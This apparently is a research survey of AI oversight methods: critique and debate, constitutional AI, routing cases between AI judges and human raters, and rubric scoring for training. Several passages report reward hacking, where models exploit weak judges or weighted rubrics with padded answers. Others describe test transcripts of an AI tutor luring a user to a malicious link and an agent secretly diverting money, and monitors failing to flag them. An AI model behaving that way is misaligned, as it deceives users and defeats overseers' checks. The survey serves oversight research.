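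Later studies have mostly examined when a critique helps. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with the weaker model as judge. A critic helped in three pairs, mainly by stopping the judge from approving wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the finding suggests testing whether both conditions hold before relying on a critic.

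A critique can itself be checked, and checking may get easier at each step. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people averaged 66% when answering maths questions from China's college entrance exam, 83% when judging an answer, and 91% when judging a critique of an answer. Some of that gain came from the extra work already done by the last step, since a majority vote among people answering directly, with comparable total effort, reached 82%. For models, the gap between answering and judging can be much wider. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 16% of a set of questions correctly, yet a much stronger model agreed with its verdicts on other answers 95% of the time.

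### Training from written principles

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people's role is to write a list of principles at the start and revise it when the results look wrong. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft using one of the principles and rewrites it. Afterwards a model compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replace human preferences as the training signal. In the original version, each comparison used one principle drawn at random, so training combined the principles by averaging over many comparisons. No person decides how to weigh the principles in a given conversation, such as when one favours the antidepressant patient's autonomy and another favours medical caution.

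Without human ratings to correct the AI judge, the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* using maths problems, where they could compare the judge's verdicts with the right answers. As training went on, a model rewarded by a weaker AI judge got higher scores from the judge while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic that argued against each solution largely prevented the fall. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training used the answer key.

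In early runs, the critic, which was trained alongside the model, learned to write longer and longer critiques, and the judge, which favoured length, sided with it almost every time. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also stopped the critic from explaining complicated errors properly. People answered none of the individual questions in this set-up, but they had to notice that the contest had gone wrong and change its rules.

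### Asking specialists what they can rule out

Some questions span so many fields that no single expert can answer them, but each expert can rule out some answers. A cardiologist, for example, may not know what a patient has but can be confident that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such exclusions to estimate how accurate an AI system is on multiple-choice questions. Each option belongs to one specialist's field. A program sends each question to a randomly chosen specialist, who says only whether the answer is the option in their own field. The question writer has therefore divided the question among the specialists, and a formula combines their responses into an estimate of the system's accuracy.

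Among the questions where the specialist said no, let *q* be the share on which the AI avoided the excluded option. With *K* options per question, the estimate is:

accuracy = (*K* − 1) × *q* − (*K* − 2)

Suppose each of 200 questions has four options, and specialists exclude one. The AI avoids the excluded option on 180 questions, so *q* is 0.9 and its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. The correction is needed because a wrong answer often avoids the excluded option too. An AI that is wrong 30% of the time has three wrong options to choose from, so on average it picks the excluded one 10% of the time.

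Exclusions carry less information than full answers. At 70% accuracy with four options, it takes about 386 exclusions to match the precision of 100 questions with known answers. The formula also magnifies errors: if specialists' mistakes shift *q* by two percentage points, the estimate moves by six. It assumes that each question has exactly one right option and that the excluded option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. Choosing the specialist at random is meant to ensure the second assumption holds. The first fails if a patient has two diseases, or if a question about how a chatbot should treat her has several defensible answers.

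### What the person has to get right

All these methods need a person to give clear and correct answers to small questions or, in constitutional AI, to write principles that will lead to correct answers later. Proofs about debate usually represent the person as an oracle, a function that returns an answer to any question. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) allows the oracle to be noisy or systematically wrong. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the guarantees depend on how often a check would pass a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. A clinic could measure both rates for comparing a drug name with a patient's record, but to measure them for spotting flattery, it would first need a set of examples that people agreed on.

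Correct small answers may still not be enough to reach a sound overall judgment. Bowkis and colleagues argue that neither debate nor recursive reward modelling has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that share a weakness. Ten reassuring test results are little better than one if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, and someone who checks each result separately may never notice that they do.

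The assumption about small answers is best supported on crisp tasks, such as exam questions and code with known bugs. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) and found that simple oversight methods had probably succeeded partly because the human evaluators knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so even good results on crisp tasks may not last. According to Elasky and colleagues, it is still a hypothesis that critics help in the same way on fuzzy tasks.

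## Do people and AI judge better when cases and subtasks are shared between them?

An AI judge that makes mistakes can still be useful if it passes to a person the cases it is likely to get wrong. This improves the verdicts only if the person judges those cases better than the AI would have. Researchers hope for complementarity, meaning that people and AI together judge more accurately than either does alone. This is a demanding standard when the AI is already a better judge than the person, because the two together must then be more accurate than the AI alone.

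### When to pass a case on

C. K. Chow, who studied machines that recognise printed characters, published the standard rule for this in 1970. A machine should decline to answer when the expected cost of its being wrong exceeds the cost of declining. If *p* is the probability that its best answer is right, it should pass the case on when:

*p* < 1 − (cost of asking a person ÷ cost of a wrong verdict)

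Suppose a wrong verdict on a chatbot's reply about antidepressants does £50 of harm, and a nurse's review costs £5. The threshold is 1 − 5/50, or 90%. If the AI judge is 85% likely to be right, accepting its verdict costs £7.50 on average, so asking the nurse is cheaper.

Chow's rule treats the cost of passing a case on as fixed, which assumes that the nurse is always right. If she is right with probability *h* and the AI judge with probability *p*, asking her is worthwhile only when *h* − *p* exceeds the cost of asking divided by the cost of a wrong verdict. Suppose the AI judge is 70% likely to be right about a conversation and the nurse 75%. Under Chow's rule, the conversation would go to her, but her advantage is worth only £2.50 and her time costs £5.

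Nobody knows *h* in advance, so in an approach called learning to defer, developers train a model to estimate it from past cases that both people and the AI have judged. Shi and colleagues point out that the standard versions treat a person's accuracy as fixed, although it changes with practice and with the help they receive.

### Calibration is not enough

Both rules rely on the AI judge's confidence to indicate how likely it is to be right. A judge is well calibrated if it is right on 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence, 90% of those where it reports 90%, and so on. Developers can often correct poor calibration by comparing reported confidence with actual results and rescaling the confidence to match.

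Good calibration doesn't guarantee that an AI judge's confidence will help decide which cases to send to humans. A judge that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to pick out the cases it is more likely to get wrong. A judge that reports 99% confidence whenever it is right and 95% whenever it is wrong is badly overconfident, but sending humans every case below 97% would catch all its mistakes.

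Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Rescaling the confidence scores barely changes AUROC, because the cases stay in roughly the same order.

Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The best measure scored 0.81 on 191 questions from eight sources. When the model judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously in 306 transcripts, no measure scored above 0.53. In one group of those transcripts, the model was wrong about 40% of the time but remained highly confident. Routing cases by confidence would therefore have been close to random on the task that most resembles overseeing an AI.

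### Guaranteeing a rate of agreement

Chow's rule assumes that the probability of error is known. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, instead choose the threshold from data, so that an AI judge agrees with people at a rate the user sets beforehand, such as 90%. The judge picks which of two AI-written answers people would prefer. The user supplies a few hundred of these comparisons that people have already judged.

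A program starts with a very strict confidence threshold, at which the AI judge decides few cases, and lowers it step by step. At each step it counts the judge's disagreements with people and calculates how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be. It stops before that figure passes 10%. If the judge decides 200 comparisons at some threshold and disagrees with people on 16, the observed rate is 8%, but with so small a sample the 90% upper confidence bound is about 11%, so the threshold fails. With 12 disagreements the bound is about 9%, and the threshold passes.

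To measure confidence, Jung and colleagues ask the model the same question several times, each time showing it examples of how a different person judged, and check how much the answers agree. If a cheap model isn't confident enough, the case goes to a stronger one. If the strongest isn't confident enough either, the case gets no verdict.

The method worked as designed. With a target of 90% agreement on which of two summaries was better, it reached the target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs and decided 55.7% of the cases. With a target of 85% on chatbot answers, it decided 63.2%. When GPT-4 judged every chatbot comparison, it agreed with people about 78% of the time. All the models tested are now old, but the guarantee doesn't depend on which model is the judge.

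The guarantee covers only the cases the AI judge decides. In the summary test, 44% of cases had no verdict, and the method doesn't send them to a person. Undecided cases also tend to be more contentious. When Jung and colleagues collected several human opinions on each chatbot comparison, an average of 82% of people sided with the majority on the undecided cases, compared with 90% on the rest. A nurse who received the undecided cases would be giving just one opinion on questions where people are more likely to disagree.

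The guarantee is also an average, so agreement could be 90% overall but only 60% on conversations about mania, if those are rare. It holds only if new cases resemble the ones that people judged beforehand. The method still worked when the new answers came from different chatbots, but a new subject could be a bigger change. Finally, the guarantee is about agreement with most raters, who may be wrong. If most of them like being flattered, an AI judge that meets its target will usually prefer flattery too.

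### Routing fact-checks to people

Jain and colleagues sent an AI judge's low-confidence cases to people, on a task with right answers. Trained fact-checkers had labelled 1,918 sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini chatbot as accurate or inaccurate. The AI judge checked each sentence up to 50 times and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict. The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote among ordinary raters. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people judged the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower and the AI judged the rest.

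On those 280 sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, a difference of 10.8 points. Because these sentences are 14.6% of the total, using people's answers for them raises overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, or about 30 extra right answers. With five or six ratings per sentence, at about 25 ratings an hour, each extra right answer took roughly two hours of human work.

Routing also left many mistakes uncorrected. The AI judge made about 236 mistakes, but only about 111 were in the 280 routed sentences. The other 125 were in sentences on which the judge was confident, so nobody would check them. Even perfect raters could not have raised overall accuracy above about 93.5%. The measured gain may also be slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold and measured the result on the same sentences.

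They then tested nine ways of using the AI to help people with the low-confidence sentences. Raters who saw its search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were individually right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for raters without help. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped raters more when the AI was right but made them less accurate when it was wrong, with no reliable gain overall. Offering to double raters' pay if they were accurate enough didn't stop them from following the AI's mistakes. Showing them two opposing arguments, a simple form of debate, made no measurable difference, though nobody had trained the model to argue both sides.

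Routed accuracy reached 91.3% with evidence-only help and a majority vote among raters. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, since Jain and colleagues opened this run to people who had done the task before. By a later round, unaided raters' average accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer gave raters a measurable benefit, and seeing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. An interface that helps new reviewers may therefore need retesting once they gain experience.

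### When splitting a question loses it

Xu and colleagues looked beyond fact-checking, assembling 1,886 questions on graduate-level science, long stories, facts that take several web searches to find, and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. They used some questions to set the routing thresholds and excluded one source whose questions GPT-5-mini almost always answered correctly, leaving 952 for the main test. The AI was right on 68.9% of these, a majority of human raters on 49.9%, and the best routing rule on 69.3%.

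The gain of 0.4 points is about four questions. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect of that size, which is about how often a standard significance test finds an effect when there is none. The result therefore doesn't establish even a small benefit. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, which limited the possible gain, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which questions those were.

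The researchers also tried their subtask method, in which people answer only the subtasks that the model is unsure of, on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. The test covered 122 questions, so there were very few of each kind. The table gives the number of right answers, counting the majority vote as the people's answer.

| Kind of question | Questions | People unaided | With subtasks | AI alone |
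|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Deception | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All, including other kinds | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

Splitting questions into subtasks helped most clearly on the web searches, where a question might depend on several facts that a person can look up one at a time. On the long stories, splitting beat unaided people but only matched the AI alone. People contributed almost nothing to the stories because the model passed them only 0.5% of the subtasks. The science questions mostly required several pieces of expert knowledge at once. On some of them, the model answered every subtask itself with high confidence and still reached the wrong conclusion.

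For the deception transcripts, the task was to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. Splitting the task produced no right answers, while tossing a coin would have produced eight or nine. In one transcript, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model divided the conversation into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another, an agent was secretly moving money to an unauthorised account. The model produced fourteen subtasks on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, was confident about all of them, and passed none to a person. Neither set of subtasks included whether the assistant was deceiving anyone.

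All of those small answers could have been correct. Better raters would not have helped, because they were never given the question that mattered. The model's confidence didn't reveal the problem either, since its confidence about weeds may have been justified. If a model split the antidepressant conversation in the same way, the subtasks might cover how long dizziness lasts and whether halving the dose is a usual first step, but not whether the reply steered the woman away from her doctor. Whoever writes the subtasks decides what the reviewers will look at, and here a model wrote them without anyone checking.

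Seventeen transcripts, one model and one set of instructions are too little evidence to show how common this failure is. Its crudest form may also be fairly easy to prevent. Shi and colleagues later had Gemini state the overall objective first and explain how each subtask related to it. Raters using that version were right on 71.7% of 106 transcripts from one of the same sources, and Gemini alone got the same score.

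However, subtasks can steer raters' answers even when the questions they ask are relevant. In another of their tasks, raters chose between two chatbot replies to a user who worried that writing for streaming audiences was changing the art. The user had preferred the first reply, and so did all three unaided raters. All three raters who were given subtasks chose the second. They saw questions such as which reply validated the user's concern with more empathy and detail, and the model had already filled in the second reply as the answer.

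### Opportunity and risk

Shi and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 3,957 questions from eight datasets and 416 raters. They define two quantities that determine how much a combination can achieve:

- **Opportunity** is the share of cases in which people are right and the AI is wrong.
- **Risk** is the share in which people are wrong and the AI is right.

For a majority of three unaided raters and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, all the questions divide as follows.

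| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

The AI was right on 65.3% of the questions and people on 62.5%. Only people were right on 12.7% of the questions, and only the AI was right on 15.5%. Always choosing the right judge when there was one would therefore raise accuracy to 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%, while sending every question to people would lower it to 62.5%. A router improves on the AI only if people are right more often than the AI on the questions it sends to them.

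The 78% figure is easy to overrate. On a yes/no question, a coin toss is right on half of the AI's mistakes, so even a coin would help a lot if someone always knew when to trust it. The same caution applies to another finding from Shi and colleagues, that pairing people with a model gives a higher ceiling than pairing Sonnet with Gemini. People may well have knowledge that both models lack, but a judge whose mistakes were just more random would also raise the ceiling. These potential gains matter in practice only if a router can identify them without knowing the correct answers.

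The tested routers mostly failed to beat the better of the two judges, human or AI, working alone. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, they scored 0.3 points below that judge on average, even though the best-performing rule for each combination was chosen after seeing the results. With all the test questions pooled, however, the best rule for combining Sonnet and unaided people beat Sonnet alone by about one point.

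Results were worst on the tasks closest to safety. Two routers, one based on how consistently the AI answered and the other on the text of the question, each missed about 59% of the chances for a human to correct the AI on deception and unsafe actions, compared with 3 or 4% on the other tasks. In one dataset, raters decided whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. People correctly said it should refuse 39 unsafe instructions on which Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so repeating the questions could not expose these mistakes.

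The router that read the question followed written rules based on the results of Xu and colleagues, who had found, for example, that people were better at noticing social manipulation and AI was better at noticing technical threats. The rules did not carry over well, and the router finished about a point below the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. A division of labour that suits one set of tasks may need new testing before anyone uses it on another.

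### Help that removes useful disagreement

Shi and colleagues also found that raters with AI help corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes. Among the questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided majorities were right on 36.7%, but majorities who saw Sonnet's three leading answers were right on only 20.6%. As a share of all questions, those that Sonnet got wrong and the majority got right fell from 12.7% to about 7%. Among the questions that Gemini got wrong, the share that people got right fell from 36.2% to 21.8% when they were given subtasks written by Gemini.

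Little of this is visible in overall accuracy, because raters with help were right more often when the AI was right. Overall accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the three answers and 64.5% with subtasks. A developer who looked only at the total might have concluded that the subtasks were mildly useful, but a reviewer contributes to oversight mostly by catching the AI's mistakes. On the unsafe plans in the robot dataset, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with the three answers and 84.9% with subtasks.

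Xu and colleagues had found a similar pattern on their 122 low-confidence questions. Showing raters the AI's two leading answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, and raters still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequate checking, although following a judge that is usually right isn't always careless.

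The evidence from Shi and colleagues is weaker than the size of the drop suggests. They collected the aided and unaided ratings in separate studies and had no record of assigning raters at random, so the groups may have differed in ability. The comparison was also sensitive to how they processed the answers. On one dataset, most of the apparent advantage of subtasks came from a software error, later corrected, that discarded about a quarter of the unaided raters' answers because they were in an unexpected format.

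### How this compares with earlier research

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two did alone. A combination can fall short of that standard and still do better than the person alone.

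Combining people and AI had better prospects where people outperformed the AI on its own. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where the three researchers work, combinations often fell short on decisions but showed more promise on creative work. These averages are discouraging for oversight, because its verdicts are decisions and the AI is increasingly the better judge. However, they come from experiments with older systems on very different tasks, and a designer can sometimes send people the cases on which they outperform the AI. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the AI was better overall, but routing picked out 280 sentences on which people were better, and people improved the result there.

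### Lay raters and answer keys

Probably few of the raters in the three oversight experiments were specialists in the questions they answered, although some had experience evaluating AI. Xu and colleagues note that experts might do much better, especially on graduate-level science. The experiments don't show whether a psychiatrist reviewing conversations about antidepressants would correct many mistakes that a lay rater would miss, or would defer to the AI as often as a lay rater would.

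The results also depend on the choice of questions. Shi and colleagues looked for datasets whose answers were at least 90% accurate and on which a screening model scored below 70%. This leaves room for people to contribute, but the AI may be wrong more often in the test than in ordinary use, where the opportunity could be smaller. The tests also leave out most disputes about values, such as the one between the psychiatrist and the patients' advocate, because nobody can calculate opportunity or risk without knowing who was right.

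The nearest test used 800 pairs of chatbot replies and counted the reply the original user had preferred as correct. On the pairs kept for testing, Sonnet chose correctly 53.4% of the time and the raters' majority vote was correct 46.1% of the time, both close to guessing. Even if the raters had seen the whole conversation, they would have been predicting somebody else's preference. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. That argument is most convincing when people are asked about their own preferences. A stranger recruited online may predict those preferences no better than a model does.

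One dataset in Shi and colleagues' collection covers bias and fairness. On its 58 test questions, the AI scored 84.5% and people scored 37.9%. But the researchers built the dataset from legislation and medical sources so that the questions would have definite answers. A high score shows that the model can identify when law or medicine calls for treating groups differently. It is not evidence about who should judge when people disagree over whether the law is fair.

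## What is lost when the parts are added back together?

An oversight judgment can go wrong even when every part of it has the right answer, because someone still has to combine the answers into one verdict. Rubrics usually do this by adding up points:

score = total weight of the criteria that the output meets ÷ total of all the positive weights

A criterion that describes something to avoid has a negative weight, so an output that meets it loses points. The formula is easy to follow, and anyone who disputes a score can see how each criterion affected it. But it assumes that meeting a criterion is worth the same number of points whatever else the output contains.

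Decision analysts, who study choices between options with several good and bad features, worked out long ago when scores for separate features can legitimately be added. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, explain the main condition, mutual preferential independence, citing a 1976 textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. The condition holds when the way someone trades some features against each other doesn't depend on the rest. For example, a person choosing a flat might accept the same extra rent for an extra room whether or not there is a balcony.

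The antidepressant case violates this condition. If the chatbot tells the woman to see her prescriber first, a detailed schedule for reducing the dose is useful because she can take it to the appointment. If the chatbot doesn't mention the prescriber, the same schedule makes it easier for her to reduce the dose on her own, and a cautious reviewer would prefer that the chatbot left it out. So no fixed number of points for the schedule is right in both cases.

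A stricter condition applies when the size of the difference between two scores matters, as it generally does in training. An improvement in one feature must then be worth the same amount whatever the other features are. In Smith and Dyer's example, better health is worth more to someone with forty years left than to someone with one, even though both would prefer to be healthier. An analyst who asks about health and lifespan separately and adds the answers can therefore rank the options wrongly. Rubric writers take the same risk when they choose a weight for each criterion on its own.

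### A missing referral

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has crushing chest pain. The rubric gives 5 points for telling him to call an ambulance and 2 points for each of five smaller items. Reply A includes all five smaller items but doesn't tell him to call an ambulance. Reply B tells him to call one and includes only the two smaller items that go with that advice.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
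|---|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance | 5 | no | yes |
| Don't drive yourself | 2 | yes | yes |
| Unlock the door and sit down | 2 | yes | yes |
| Common causes of chest pain | 2 | yes | no |
| Questions for a later appointment | 2 | yes | no |
| Diet and exercise | 2 | yes | no |
| **Score, adding each item** | **15** | **10** | **9** |
| **Score, adding two groups** | **15** | **6** | **9** |

Reply A scores one point higher, although it might lead to the man's death. In the last row, the first three items count only if all three are present, and the same rule applies to the last three. Reply A then loses all its points for the emergency group and keeps 6, while Reply B keeps 9, so Reply B now scores higher.

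Raising the ambulance to 7 points would also put Reply B ahead, but the weight needed grows with the number of minor items. Grouping has a different drawback. A reply that told the man to call an ambulance but didn't mention the door would get no points for the emergency group, the same as a reply that never mentioned an ambulance.

Expert-written rubrics can have this weakness too. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 60 of them and found that in the worst case, where an output fails only the essential criterion with the smallest weight, it keeps 95% of the score on average. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, the less essential criteria tended to have the larger weights. A language model simulating a panel of five experts decided which criteria were essential, so the human author's weights may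 have been right in some of these cases.

### What a model learns from a weighted sum

When developers use the rubric score as a training reward, the model can learn to make up for a missing major item with minor ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions. An AI judge checked each criterion, and the weighted sum was the reward.

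The researchers then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. These criteria test whether the reply got the main decision right, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text.

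| How the model was rewarded | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups, rewritten, with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by about five points but cut appropriateness by more than half. The model's answers became four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Much shorter answers were barely more appropriate, so length wasn't the main problem.

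The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

The full remedy sorted the criteria into a few groups, rewrote each group as a single description, and added a failure clause that cancels the group's points for errors such as delaying urgent care. This raised appropriateness to 36.8, recovering less than 40% of the loss. Points from different groups still add up, so the model could gain by writing more. A version that gave partial credit within groups did about as well, and so did asking the judge for one score on the whole checklist. The damage therefore seems to come from rewarding each criterion separately, and reducing it may not require a strict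 all-or-nothing rule.

An AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced both sets of scores, so the drop is not a clinical finding about patient care. When the researchers removed the rubric and asked for a simple preference, DeepSeek chose the untrained model's medical answers in 66% of pairs and an OpenAI judge chose them in 94%, which supports the medical result. On science questions, though, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model in about 1% of pairs and the OpenAI judge preferred it in 90%, so it is unclear whether training helped or harmed those answers. Training on a weighted sum improved the appropriateness of creative and other writing by 16 points, so the effect also varies by subject.

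### Judge errors and missing criteria

A bad answer can get a high rubric score because the judge credits it with something it doesn't contain, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes by training models with a weak AI judge or a strong one and checking the results with a panel of three leading models.

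The exploitation rate measures judge errors. It is the weighted share of newly met criteria, according to the judge used in training, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medicine and between 19% and 28% on science. The strong judge therefore removed most of the problem, but some of the apparent progress was still false.

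About 36% of the judges' errors involved criteria with several elements, where the answer contained only some of them. Grouping criteria risks the same error, because a group is itself a criterion with several elements. A careless judge could read Reply A's advice about driving and the door and pass the whole emergency group without noticing that the reply never tells the man to call an ambulance.

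Missing criteria caused trouble even with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained medical model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% was for content being true or for something unwanted being absent. HealthBench, whose criteria people wrote, is less lopsided, at about 76% and 22%. The imbalance is understandable, because a doctor can list the facts a good answer needs but not all the ways an answer can be misleading, bloated or overconfident. This is a practical form of the philosophers'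 doubt about writing moral judgment down.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the weighted sum more. Both probably contribute, since the sum rewards extra material and the missing criteria mean that nothing penalizes it.

### What the checks require

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that what the checks required mattered much more than replacing the judge or rewording its instructions, which designers often do when they see bad verdicts. They built twelve imaginary company computer systems with known security weaknesses and had AI judges grade reports on them, some correct and others with a planted flaw. A report passed only if it met every check.

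Six checks written by hand passed about 96% of the correct reports, and twelve checks written by a model passed about 4%. Both sets caught every flaw. Presenting the same checks as a paragraph or as five-point scales, or switching between three Claude models as the judge, changed these figures by a few points at most. Across all the rubrics, the share of correct reports that passed ranged from 2% to 100%.

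The model's checks failed good reports for lacking things the task didn't require, such as advice on fixing each weakness. These errors add up quickly when a report must pass every check. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good reports, and their errors are independent, only about 60% of good reports will pass all ten. The problem is also easy to miss. One set of model-written checks passed only 5.6% of correct reports, but it would be 89% accurate on a test in which nine out of ten reports are flawed.

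This is compatible with *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, in which the wording stayed the same and a new way of combining the answers made a large difference, because Asgari and colleagues' comparisons of format kept the rule for passing the same, or nearly so. When they relaxed the rule to allow one failed check, the same model-written checks passed 69.4% of correct reports instead of 5.6%. The exception to their finding about format also suggests that the way answers are combined matters. On a set of AI answers that people had labelled as faithful to their sources or not, ten checks passed 41% of the faithful answers as a checklist and 75% as a paragraph, probably because a judge reading a paragraph doesn't fail a good answer over one borderline inference.

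The two experiments also used the rubric for different purposes, one to train a model that could learn to exploit the sum and the other to grade finished reports. Together, they suggest that requiring items jointly is safe only if each item is necessary. If someone added "take an aspirin" to the emergency group in the chest pain example, a reply that rightly omitted it for a man with an aspirin allergy would lose all the points for advising an ambulance.

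Asking a model to improve the checks made them worse. After four rounds of revision by Claude Opus, the share of correct reports that passed the hand-written checks fell from 97% to about 6% in one run and 11% in another. Showing the model 36 reports labelled "pass" or "fail" raised the share that passed its own checks from 5.6% to over 80%. On the dataset with human labels, a similar step raised the share from 43% to 71%, but one more round of unguided revision lowered it to 46%. People's time may therefore be better spent giving a few dozen verdicts on whole outputs than reviewing the wording of every criterion.

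### Scoring moral reasoning

*MOREBENCH* (2025) scores a model's moral reasoning with a weighted sum. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI research agent could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each dilemma has at least twenty criteria, with weights from −3 for something critically harmful to +3 for something critically important. An AI judge checks the reasoning against each criterion, and a formula adds up the results.

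The main advantage is that the score doesn't depend on which answer the model reaches. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions, and the two sets scored almost the same on average, 0.53 and 0.55. Thirty cases are too few to rule out a small bias, but the method is still an advance on tests with an answer key. The criteria also show where reasoning is weak. The models tested met around 80% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but fewer than half of those about weighing considerations against each other.

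The experts were instructed to write criteria that each covered a single aspect and didn't overlap. Adding up the results therefore gives the same credit for noticing a consideration, however the rest of the reasoning uses it. A model could earn points for listing the sick children, the reporting rules and the public's trust without noticing that diverting the medicine would take it from other children who are just as ill. About a quarter of the criteria assess whether the reasoning brings the considerations together, but a model that fails them only loses some points and keeps its full credit for the considerations it listed.

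The AI judge used for the main results is also imperfect, scoring about 76 out of 100 on F1, a measure of how well its decisions matched an expert's. In several model families, smaller models beat larger ones, possibly because they write out more of their reasoning and so meet more criteria. A second version of the score corrects for length. *MOREBENCH* was built to compare models, and a developer who used it as a training reward would probably get longer lists of considerations before better judgment.

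### Why formulas often beat experts

Instead of using a formula, an expert can read the answers to the smaller questions and combine them in her head. Psychologists have compared the two methods since the 1950s, and experts have done surprisingly badly. Paul Meehl's 1954 book made the comparison a central dispute in applied psychology. *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, by Grove and Lloyd, credits him with a crucial distinction between gathering information and combining it. For example, a psychiatrist can interview a patient and rate how severe each symptom is, and then either she or a formula can turn the ratings into a prediction.

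In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Pollock quotes a later preface in which Meehl counted 136 studies and wrote that no more than 5% favoured the clinician.

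The formulas often relied on human judgment for their inputs. In an early study predicting patients' responses to shock therapy, the inputs were fairly vague impressions of the kind psychiatric staff formed every day. The formula still predicted markedly better than the staff did.

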